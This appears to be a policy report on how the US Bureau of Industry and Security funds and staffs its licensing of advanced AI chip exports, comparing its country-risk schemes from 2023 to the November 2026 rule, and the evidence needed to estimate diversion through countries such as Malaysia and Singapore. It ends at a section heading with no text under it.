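# Funding and Workload of Export-Control Agencies under Risk-Based Licensing of Advanced Chips

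## The export-control agency, the chips and the licence

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country, who may receive them and for what purpose. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, runs the controls on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022, those controls have covered the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence, as well as the servers that contain them.

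BIS is a small agency. At the end of fiscal year 2024 it had 585 funded positions for all its duties, about 9 percent of them vacant, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. BIS staff must identify the countries, buyers and shipments likely to leak chips to barred users, and some members of Congress doubt that the agency has the resources to do it.

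### Why the United States restricts chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its original reasons for the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to improve the calculations behind nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and was running AI surveillance tools on its own citizens. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS focused more on AI models themselves, arguing that a model trained on such chips can help people design and use weapons. In its latest statement, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS added cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation to its reasons.

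The same processor can serve a weapons laboratory or an online shop, so a licensing official can learn almost nothing about the danger by inspecting the chip. The official has to find out who will hold it, where, and what that person will do with it, which creates most of the agency's work.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) invited comments on its 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that broad controls would block exports of basic American products and leave the market to foreign makers, including Chinese ones. BIS replied that it shared the concern about acting alone and intended the controls to be as focused as possible. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that exports of one powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, to China would be refused, and replaced it with case-by-case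 review. Reviewing each application is more work for officials than administering a near-total ban on such chips.

### How a lawful sale becomes a diversion

Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to an unauthorised user, use or country. It usually starts with a sale that looks ordinary. For example, a distributor orders servers for a data centre in a country with light rules, and the exporter ships them with the paperwork in order. The distributor, or somebody further down the chain, then sells the servers to a buyer in China. The exporter may have been part of the plan or known nothing about it.

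American law still applies after the first delivery, covering both a "reexport", which is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an "in-country transfer", which is a change of user or use within the same country. The onward sale to China therefore needs its own licence. But there are no American customs officers at the border the servers cross, and the local authorities may have no reason to inspect the shipment.

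Recent prosecutions illustrate the pattern, though they rest so far on allegations. In March 2026 the Department of Justice announced the indictment of three people for conspiring to send American-assembled AI servers to China (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). On 8 December it announced charges against a further defendant and alleged that part of the traffic was on behalf of a company called Megaspeed and its customers (*Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, was apparently speaking of the same case when he told a House committee about a "multi-billion dollar scheme" that ran through Southeast Asia (*FY27 BIS Budget*, prepared testimony, 2026). In a separate case, the defendants allegedly tried to buy chips worth millions of dollars from a Californian company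 and route them through Thailand (Department of Justice, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*).

A company in China that is barred from obtaining a chip can also use it by renting computing time in a data centre elsewhere. BIS began requiring a licence for large rentals of this kind only in November 2026.

### The agency and its law

BIS takes its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which the President signed on 13 August 2018 as part of that year's defence authorisation law. The act authorises the government to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers, to keep a list of controlled items and to require licences for them. The detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (title 15 of the federal code of regulations, parts 730 to 774), which BIS amends when it changes policy.

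ECRA lets BIS put an export rule into force on the day it is published, as it did with the chip rules of January and November 2026. Most federal agencies must first publish a proposed rule and wait for comments. Issuing rules this quickly adds to the staff's work, because exporters then ask the agency what the new text means. One commenter on the 2022 chip rule complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it. BIS disagreed but simplified the rule. It had already held public briefings, published answers to common questions and trained its staff to give consistent advice.

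Two parts of BIS do the export-control work. Export Administration writes the regulations, decides licence applications and negotiates with partner governments. Export Enforcement checks foreign buyers, advises companies on compliance and employs special agents with law-enforcement powers to investigate suspected violations. Its export control officers live abroad, visit buyers and deal with the local authorities.

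The agency's budget also pays for work that has little to do with chips. Its Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, which dates from fiscal year 2022, looks for threats from foreign adversaries in technology that Americans buy. The office's largest current task is a rule that bars Chinese and Russian software and hardware from connected cars. Export Administration runs the "Section 232" investigations that lead to tariffs on steel, copper and other goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) describes the agency as conducting far more of these investigations than ever before. Licensing officers also handle certain firearms and commercial satellite parts. Only part of BIS's total money and staff therefore goes to export controls, and a smaller part goes to advanced chips.

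### What decides whether an exporter needs a licence

A licence is permission from BIS to make a particular export. Whether a company needs one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use.

The item comes down to a classification number and some arithmetic. Advanced chips fall mainly under control number 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. To set the boundary, the rules use total processing performance (TPP), which the technology site Tom's Hardware, in *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*, explains in plain words. One takes the number of operations that the chip performs per second, in trillions, and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on:

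TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The count leaves out "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and lets manufacturers advertise double the speed. Chips generally handle short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale.

Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of 15,840, a figure that *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* takes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. That corresponds to 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 1,980 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The H200's TPP is more than three times the main limit in the rules, 4,800. The H20, a weaker processor that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has a TPP of 2,368.

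TPP does not measure a chip's memory, which affects how well the chip runs large models. The H200 and the older H100 have the same TPP, as the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* points out, but the H200 has more memory. BIS accounted for memory in its January 2026 case-by-case policy for China, which covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 only if their memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves in and out of memory, is also below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

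The regulations sort destination countries into lettered groups and treat all members of a group the same way for a given purpose. Group A:5 contains favoured partners. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Groups D:1 and D:4 cover other countries of concern, and a country can belong to several groups. A risk-tiered scheme is one in which the rules for a shipment depend on the destination's risk group. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended such a scheme worldwide, but BIS never enforced the rule and has now formally withdrawn it.

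The recipient can trigger a licence requirement regardless of the destination. Advanced chips need a licence if the recipient's ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule by opening a subsidiary in Europe. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign parties that may not receive specified items without a licence. The government can list a party if it reasonably believes that the party is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. An exporter also needs a licence if it knows that a shipment will go into a prohibited kind of project, even when neither the country nor the buyer would trigger the requirement.

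BIS and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State can each review a licence application. The regulations set the standard for review. Under a presumption of approval, officials normally grant the licence unless they find a problem. Under a presumption of denial, they normally refuse it, and under case-by-case review they start with no presumption. Case-by-case review requires the most thought per application and also attracts more applications, because companies are more likely to apply when they don't expect a refusal. BIS estimated that its January 2026 change for China would bring about 100 additional applications a year for this reason.

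Not every controlled shipment needs an individual licence. A licence exception is a standing permission to export if the exporter meets stated conditions. One exception for advanced chips, as it stood in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), let companies send specified items to most D:1 and D:4 countries without notifying the agency. A validated end user is a foreign buyer that BIS has approved in advance, so that American suppliers can ship to it repeatedly under one general authorisation. BIS opened this programme to data centres in October 2024. According to *Export License Exception Expanded*, by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a data centre must meet strict physical and cyber-security standards at the outset, and its suppliers then avoid filing multiple separate applications.

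An end-use check is a visit or inquiry by US officials to confirm who has an item and what it is for. Before BIS decides an application, a check can show whether the supposed buyer is a working business with a plausible need for the goods. After shipment, officials visit to see whether the servers are still in the building.

### How the agency gets its money

ECRA gives BIS powers and duties but no yearly budget. Congress funds the agency through appropriations for a fiscal year that begins on 1 October and is named after the calendar year in which it ends. First, the President's request proposes how much each agency should spend. The House and Senate appropriations committees then write their own bills, often with different figures. An appropriation is enacted when both chambers agree on one text and the President signs it.

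Press reports and advocates often confuse proposed funding with enacted funding, and for BIS the two amounts can differ widely. An agency cannot hire staff with money that has only been requested, or that is in a bill only one chamber has passed. In *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, the trade lawyer Olga Torres (2026) compared the $450 million requested for fiscal year 2027 with the $235 million enacted for 2026, and noted that Congress would decide the final level.

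If Congress has not enacted an appropriations bill when the fiscal year starts, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds agencies for some weeks or months at roughly the previous year's rate. Agencies normally cannot start new programmes under it, so an agency that has asked for a large expansion must wait. If Congress passes neither, agencies that depend on annual appropriations have to suspend all but essential work. Congress can also add money outside the yearly cycle through a supplemental appropriation, as it did for BIS in 2022 after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

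### Where the staff time goes

When BIS controls chips by risk, its staff have to judge countries, judge licence applications and check on chips after export. To judge a country, officials need evidence about its trade, its companies and its government's willingness to act against smugglers, and they need to revisit the judgement when trade patterns shift. The November 2026 rule named five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion and let the Secretary of Commerce add others, so the department has to keep monitoring. For each application, staff examine one buyer and one proposed use, and other departments also review the case. Checks after export require agents, analysts and officers abroad who can visit a data centre and count the chips there.

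Saving work in one of these places tends to create work in another. If BIS lets chips flow to a country without licences, it has no applications to read for that country, but it also has no file identifying the buyer, so an officer who later looks for the servers has to start from shipping records and whatever the exporter kept. If BIS requires a licence for every shipment, it gets the buyers' names in advance but has to review a queue of applications, most of them for harmless buyers.

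## How US rules sort countries by diversion risk

Since 2023 BIS has tried several ways of deciding which countries require a licence for exports of advanced chips. It has borrowed lists made for other purposes, written a worldwide scheme that it never enforced, given one country more favourable treatment by special rule and, most recently, named five countries that it considers risky. Some of these schemes require little of officials beyond reading applications, while others require them to keep accounts of computing power for more than a hundred countries or to find out who is renting time in a foreign data centre.

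### The country groups of 2023

BIS aimed its original chip rule, of October 2022, at China. A year later it extended the licence requirement to more countries, as part of a package meant to close loopholes in the first rule, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The agency reused three existing country groups: D:5, D:1 (countries of national security concern) and D:4 (missile technology). A chip bound for a country in any of these groups needed a licence, unless the country also belonged to A:5 or to A:6, a further group of partners.

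An exporter can look up the destination country in a table to see whether it needs to apply for a licence. Officials then use judgement when they review the application. They started from a presumption of approval for most D:1 and D:4 countries and a presumption of denial for D:5. The rule on buyers with parent companies in D:5 countries or Macau takes more work, because someone has to trace the ownership.

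The scheme's weakness is that BIS had created the country groups for other purposes. Chip exports to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) needed licences because the country was on the missile-technology list, which has little bearing on whether local distributors resell servers. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia were outside the licence requirement, although prosecutors and reporters have since traced several alleged smuggling routes through Southeast Asia. BIS received no applications for exports to those four countries unless the buyer had a parent company from China or another D:5 country.

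### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a licence for advanced chips to every destination and relaxed that requirement through new licence exceptions. It also introduced a control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain closed AI models.

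The rule had three tiers. The top tier consisted of 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany and Japan, whose companies could receive chips without individual licences. The D:5 countries and Macau made up the bottom tier, where BIS kept its presumption of denial. All other countries were in the middle tier. The tiers did not match the older groups, since Poland and Switzerland, both members of A:5, were in the middle tier with most of Asia, Africa and Latin America.

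For buyers in the middle tier, the rules depended more on the amount of computing power ordered than on the country. Under a small-order exception, one buyer could receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million a year, or about 1,700 of Nvidia's H200s. Larger orders needed a licence and counted towards a national limit of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H200s. Officials would normally approve applications until a country reached its limit, and refuse them after that.

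Operators of large data centres could avoid the national quantity by getting approval in advance as validated end users. The rule split this status in two:

- A "universal" validated end user had its headquarters in the United States or another top-tier country and could build across most of the world under one authorisation. It had to keep at least three-quarters of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and could place no more than 7 percent in any single country outside them.
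- A "national" validated end user received approval for one country, with a ceiling that rose to about 320,000 chips of the H200's class by the end of 2027.

Granting either status would have taken far more thought than checking a table. CustomsMobile's copy of the *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* (2026) required applicants to show either a credible plan for meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards or a record of having met them. Applicants could also show either a plan or a record for complying with US export law and respecting human rights. Officials can check a record against files and past inspections, but a plan for an unbuilt facility is much harder to assess, and many applicants in new markets would have had only a plan.

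To enforce the quantity limits, BIS would also have needed a running total of approved computing power for each middle-tier country, and a policy for choosing between two large applications when the remaining allocation could not cover both. The small-order exception would have reduced the number of applications, but a smuggler could have multiplied the allowance by setting up several companies, and officials would have had to detect the link between them from shipping data.

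The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members sell the chips, objected strongly. SIA (2025) told BIS that the rule relied on inaccurate data and imposed worldwide licensing and national quotas on mainstream products, whatever their use and however small the cluster. The complaint about small clusters was somewhat overstated, because the rule included an exception for 1,700 chips. But SIA was right about the reach of the rule, which brought in dozens of friendly countries that had never needed chip licences before.

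Exporters were due to start complying with most of the changes on 15 May 2025, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, another summary by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. On 13 May, BIS, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to second-tier status. Morrison Foerster also points to protests from industry and from US partners and allies. Nobody therefore knows how many applications the scheme would have produced or how quickly BIS could have handled them.

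For eighteen months after the announcement, the regulations still required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, but BIS enforced the requirement only for the 2023 country groups and for companies with parents in D:5 countries or Macau. Exporters had to read the agency's guidance alongside the regulations to learn which requirements applied in practice.

### The promotion of the United Arab Emirates

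On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE from two restricted country groups, D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4, to a favoured one, A:5. The rule appeared in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

Diversion risk was only part of BIS's case for the change. The agency praised the UAE's trade controls and noted that a BIS export control officer stationed there works with local authorities. It also cited the two countries' military partnership, the UAE's position as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. BIS called the country a critical logistics hub, which in other cases is a reason for suspicion because goods passing through a busy port are easy to redirect. It gave no count of diverted shipments or failed inspections to show that the risk had fallen.

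Membership of A:5 eased the UAE's access to chips less than it usually would, because BIS kept the licence requirement and exempted only named recipients. UAE government agencies can receive advanced chips without a licence, but this exemption does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors. Certain US-headquartered AI companies and their subsidiaries are also exempt. So are two Emirati AI companies, but they must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep the exemption. Any other company can ask BIS for approval, and officials weigh national security, foreign policy and the applicant's compliance record case by case. BIS said it intended to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company.

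For chips, the main decision is thus now about the company rather than the country. Officials have to vet each candidate once and then notice if an approved company changes its owners or its business.

BIS expected the rule to cut licence applications by about 50 a year, saving 25 hours of paperwork and $950. These hours cover only the time exporters spend filling in forms, roughly half an hour per application. They exclude the time officials spend reviewing applications, so they are almost no use for estimating staffing needs. BIS also estimated that using a licence exception takes an average of 1.5 hours of paperwork, three times as long as an application, and expected that burden to grow as more companies used the exceptions.

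### The rule of November 2026

The current scheme is an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027. The rule is 132 pages long, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. It puts the 2023 country groups back into the written law, adds a short list of risky countries and creates a separate control based on what a data centre does.

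The short list is Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Advanced chips going to any of them now need a licence. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. A country can qualify without being on the missile or embargo lists, so this is the first BIS chip list whose stated test is diversion.

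The requirement does not apply to buyers with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States, but the company that exports, reexports or transfers the chips must report to BIS. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, described a two-tier market in which local and other foreign operators in Singapore face strict licensing, while Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google are exempt. Because BIS receives reports on these exempt sales instead of applications, it can still learn where the chips went but cannot refuse the sales beforehand.

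#### Data centres that serve Chinese companies

The other new licence requirement depends on who the data centre's customer is, regardless of where the data centre is located. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the law firm Wiley (2026) explains that Chinese companies could previously rent chips abroad because of a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations.

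An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau, or to companies with an ultimate parent there. In H200s, at 15,840 TPP each, the threshold works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 chips

That is about 95 common eight-chip servers. An operator using the weaker H20 would need more than 5,000 chips to reach the same figure. The threshold is less than half of what one buyer could have received each year under the Diffusion Rule's small-order exception, though it applies to computing power rented to a particular group of customers rather than chips bought.

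BIS counts "linked" data centres together, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading chips across them. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as one. The requirement also covers later changes. If a data centre fills its racks for local customers and then starts renting large amounts of power to a Chinese company, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a licence at that point. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

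The Bureau of Industry and Security will review these applications case by case. It excluded "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it considers them less dangerous. This exclusion may be hard to enforce, because the same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day, and an official can't tell which they are doing by looking at the servers.

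The exemption for American buyers applies to the five-country list. It does not appear, from the rule's wording, to cover the data-centre control, so an American cloud company in Singapore would still need a licence to rent more than the threshold to a Chinese customer. Operators therefore have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, and officials have to judge whether the ownership information is credible.

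BIS also made claims about the legal status of data centres that rented to Chinese companies before November. Morrison Foerster call these claims significant but contestable, and operators could obviously cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions in their defence.

#### Factories, repeal and penalties for countries

The rule also requires a chip factory to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre processors unless it can show otherwise. BIS has now reduced the ways to rebut this presumption when the chip's designer is in a country to which exports require a licence. This gives officials more say over a company that has its own chips made abroad instead of buying Nvidia's.

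The rule also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including several licence exceptions and the control on model weights. BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing, and it still controls foreign-made chips worldwide if they depend on American technology. In Brazil, Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) pointed out that the licence requirement covers chips from American companies even when they are made outside the United States.

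The Bureau of Industry and Security promised to watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond by restricting imports, adding licence requirements, moving the country to a more restricted country group or acting against individual companies. This commits the US government to judging how well foreign governments enforce American rules, including governments not on any list today.

### Why these five countries?

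The rule gives diversion risk as the reason for the list but describes that risk in two ways. Its summary calls the risk in the five countries "higher-than-normal", which implies a comparison with other countries, while its background section calls it "unacceptable", which implies a fixed limit. The difference would matter to an official deciding whether to add a sixth country, since a country can be riskier than average and still acceptable. Johnson attributes the finding to Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce.

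It is also unclear how much analysts at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) contributed. In a statement released with the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's security staff. Agencies don't usually disclaim authorship of their own regulations. BIS staff may still have supplied evidence, but they now have to administer a list drawn up by others and explain it to exporters.

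Recent events largely explain how the rule sorts countries by diversion risk. Megaspeed, the data-centre company central to the alleged server-smuggling case, has its headquarters in Singapore, a subsidiary in Indonesia and a large site under construction in Malaysia. Ang (2026) noted in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that the rule came days after reports about the company's ties to Nvidia's chief executive. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Thailand was the alleged route in a separate prosecution.

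Brazil does not fit this pattern. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticized the rule for giving no reason for the country's listing, and suggested that the most likely reason is TikTok's planned data centre at the port of Pecém. If that guess is right, the concern is less about smuggled servers than about a company with Chinese owners using the chips in Brazil. The data-centre control might not cover that case, because a social media company could claim its exclusion for recommender systems. A licence requirement for all of Brazil would still let officials review the shipment.

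Singapore shows how easily trade figures can mislead assessments of diversion risk. The country accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's reported revenue, but only 1 percent of the chips are in use there, according to 2025 statistics cited in Tham (2026), *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to their final destinations without entering the country. A ranking of countries by sales would put Singapore near the top largely because companies send their invoices there. This does not rule out diversion, since chips are also harder to track when one country records the sale and another receives the shipment.

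The governments concerned have mostly responded by offering to cooperate. Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but would help American officials check how companies there use their chips, as it did in June 2025 when BIS inspected Megaspeed. On 17 November, Singapore and the United States agreed to work on practical arrangements for trusted access to American technology. Ang reported that a Thai vice minister had told reporters that Thailand did not want to be a hub for shipments to China and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia was asking its industry about the likely effects. Three days before BIS announced the rule, Malaysia had begun checking with its customs officers whether anyone had re-exported imported chips.

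Brazil's government was still assessing the impact. In *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, Queiroz (2026) noted that the licence requirement could affect a supercomputer the government plans to buy and private data centres it is encouraging through its Redata programme. He stressed that the measure is not an embargo, because Washington can approve each sale. How much it hurts Brazil will depend on how BIS officials use that discretion and how long they take.

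### What each scheme leaves to officials

Even the most mechanical of these schemes needs people to apply it. The table compares the judgements they must make, excluding the routine review of licence applications.

| Scheme | What decides the treatment | Who sets the list | Judgements left to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country groups, October 2023 | Membership of D:1, D:4 or D:5; location of the buyer's ultimate parent | BIS, reusing groups made for other controls | Who ultimately owns a buyer; whether a particular sale overcomes the presumption for its country |
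| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | One of three tiers; size of the order; status of the data centre | BIS | How much of each country's quantity remains; whether small buyers are connected; whether a data centre's security plan is credible |
| UAE rule, July 2026 | Whether the recipient is on an approved list | BIS, company by company | Whether a company has the controls and the record to deserve approval; whether it still does after a change of owner |
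| Five-country list, November 2026 | Destination; whether the buyer or its parent is American | Secretary of Commerce, consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser | Which countries to add or remove; whether a buyer is really American; what the exporters' reports reveal |
| Data-centre control, November 2026 | Computing power supplied to companies from D:5 countries or Macau | Written into the rule | Who the customers are; whether separate sites are linked; whether the work is a recommender system or something else |

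## What it takes to judge a country's diversion risk

The November 2026 rule named five risky countries, but the government did not publish the analysis behind the list. An official doing that analysis from scratch would want to know roughly how many chips a country leaks in a year. The simplest estimate multiplies two numbers:

Expected diversion = volume of chips entering the country × share diverted

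"Expected" here means a statistical average over the possible outcomes, because nobody can observe the share directly. In a hypothetical example, Country A imports 200,000 chips a year and 3 percent of them leak to barred users, while Country B imports 5,000 and 40 percent leak.

- Country A: 200,000 × 3% = 6,000 chips
- Country B: 5,000 × 40% = 2,000 chips

A much larger share of B's chips is diverted, but A loses three times as many chips. Halving diversion in A would therefore save 3,000 chips, more than ending it in B would. But a licence requirement for A would also cover the 194,000 chips that are not diverted, while one for B would inconvenience few honest buyers. Officials can use the total to decide where to look, but they also need the share to decide how strict a country's rule should be. It would also be better to measure diversion in computing power than in chips, since one new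 processor can replace several old ones.

### Imports and re-exports

Volume should be easier to find, at least for goods shipped from the United States. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that exporters must file shipment details electronically before goods leave the country, and that BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can all read these filings. But a server shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia doesn't pass through the United States, so officials need the seller's records or another government's statistics.

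Each seller knows only its own sales. In criticising the plan for national chip quotas, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025) argued that a company could not tell whether its shipment would take a country over the limit unless a US agency added up sales across the whole industry, including foreign firms. An agency that wants to rank countries by volume has to add up the same sales.

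Outside researchers have done some of this work. The research group Epoch AI runs a public database of AI chip imports, built from customs and production data. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

An analyst who has found trade figures for Malaysia still has much work to do in interpreting them. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports that the country imported $6.45 billion worth of graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) in the first four months of 2025, against $4.88 billion in the whole of 2024. Those numbers come from Taiwanese government data via a post on X. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of "computer systems" to Malaysia also jumped,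 from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $1.87 billion in March 2025. TrendForce put the March 2025 figure at $2.4 billion, although both outlets credit the same Taiwanese agency. "Computer systems" is also a broad customs category that does not separate AI servers from other machines.

Some of those chips could lawfully leave Malaysia again, because the country assembles servers as well as using them. TrendForce (2025) reported that the American manufacturer Super Micro could produce up to 5,000 server racks a month at its new plant in Johor. An analyst therefore has to distinguish between chips that stay in Malaysian data centres, chips that leave lawfully inside finished servers, and chips that leave unlawfully.

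One way to look for the unlawful part is to compare two countries' trade records, since a shipment should appear as an export in one and an import in the other. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

That gap allows a rough check on Malaysia's share. The country's GPU imports from January 2024 to April 2025 totaled about $11.3 billion, so even if the whole $3.2 billion gap were diverted AI hardware, it would be at most 28 percent of imports. The true share is probably well below that, because the import total leaves out the last eight months of 2025 and some of the servers may not have been AI servers. Part of the gap may also arise because one customs office records where a machine was made and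 another records where it went next. On the other hand, smugglers who mislabel hardware may keep it out of both countries' trade records.

Shipment records can show routes that don't appear in national totals. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS warned that its findings almost certainly understate the volume. Still, Vietnam and India are not on the November list.

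### Buyers, owners and data centres

Customs records list quantities and some names, but rarely the person who will end up with the chips. Nvidia sells partly through server makers and a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald note that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for a later resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips. They cannot avoid liability by deliberately ignoring warning signs, but their records contain less information about the buyer with each resale.

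In May 2025, BIS issued guidance listing eleven warning signs, including customers who began ordering advanced chips only after the controls started in October 2022, companies with almost no online presence and commercial orders to residential addresses, according to WorldECR's *US issues guidance on advanced chip diversion amid crackdown on third-country shipments* (2025). These signs help a seller screen one customer, but assessing a country would require someone to collect the results from all the sellers and see how often the signs appear.

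Ownership links to China take longer to trace. Megaspeed, the company in the alleged server-smuggling case, was reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, and C4ADS described a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. C4ADS did not confirm those ties, even though Megaspeed is one of the most closely examined companies in the trade. Company registers name shareholders, but a shareholder can hold the stake for somebody else, so intelligence agencies may have the only evidence of who controls a company. An official outside those agencies might be able to use their conclusion but not show it to an exporter or a foreign government.

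Checking whether a buyer has anywhere to put the chips is often more practical. BIS's warning signs include a data centre that does not or cannot confirm that it has the necessary infrastructure, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's CM Trade Law. Power connections, cooling equipment and floor space are expensive and hard to hide, so they are better evidence than a signed statement.

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000, according to press reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That left about 50,000 unaccounted for, more than a third of the total. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and chips can be in a warehouse or in transit on the day of a count. Epoch acknowledged that none may have reached China. But a gap this large would justify a visit, and officials could find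 it only by comparing import records with the seller's count.

### Local law and cooperation

An official also has to judge whether the country would stop a smuggler if it found one. Fortune (2025) reports that in March 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, and that the trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said he had set up a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules. Malaysia introduced its own curbs on AI chips in July. The official would want to know how many exporters have since applied for permits, how many shipments customs has opened and whether any cases have gone to court.

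A government can also act against diversion without enforcing American law. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025, after suspicions that servers containing restricted Nvidia chips had gone on to Malaysia. The charge did not depend on US export rules. A checklist based on whether a country has matching export controls would miss this kind of enforcement.

Cooperation with American inspectors is easier to observe, because BIS knows whether a government answered its requests and let its officers in. But it is easy to overrate, because a government can cooperate fully while the company being inspected deceives the officers, as prosecutors say happened in the Super Micro case.

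No single office holds all this material. The table shows where an analyst would have to look for it. The refresh intervals are estimates based on how quickly the facts change, not figures from a BIS timetable.

| Evidence | Who holds it | When to refresh it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers entering | Sellers, for their own sales; BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs, for exports from the United States; foreign customs offices | Every quarter, or monthly during a surge |
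| Re-exports | Customs offices in the transit country and at the destination; shipping companies | Every quarter |
| Past cases | BIS, prosecutors and intelligence agencies; journalists | As cases arrive, with a full review each year |
| Owners and directors | Company registers; sellers' customer files; intelligence agencies, for hidden owners | At each large order and after a change of owner |
| Capacity against purchases | Data-centre operators; power companies; sellers that service the equipment | Twice a year for large sites |
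| Local law and its enforcement | Foreign ministries and courts; US embassies | Each year and after a change in the law |
| Cooperation with checks | Export control officers and the State Department | After each request |

Approved data centres in the validated end-user programme already keep inventory logs and report to BIS every six months, as Avellar and Grunewald note. The general record-keeping rules do not require other buyers to keep such logs. BIS's licence and shipping files show what a company has received, which can differ greatly from what is in the building today.

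### The smuggling prosecutions

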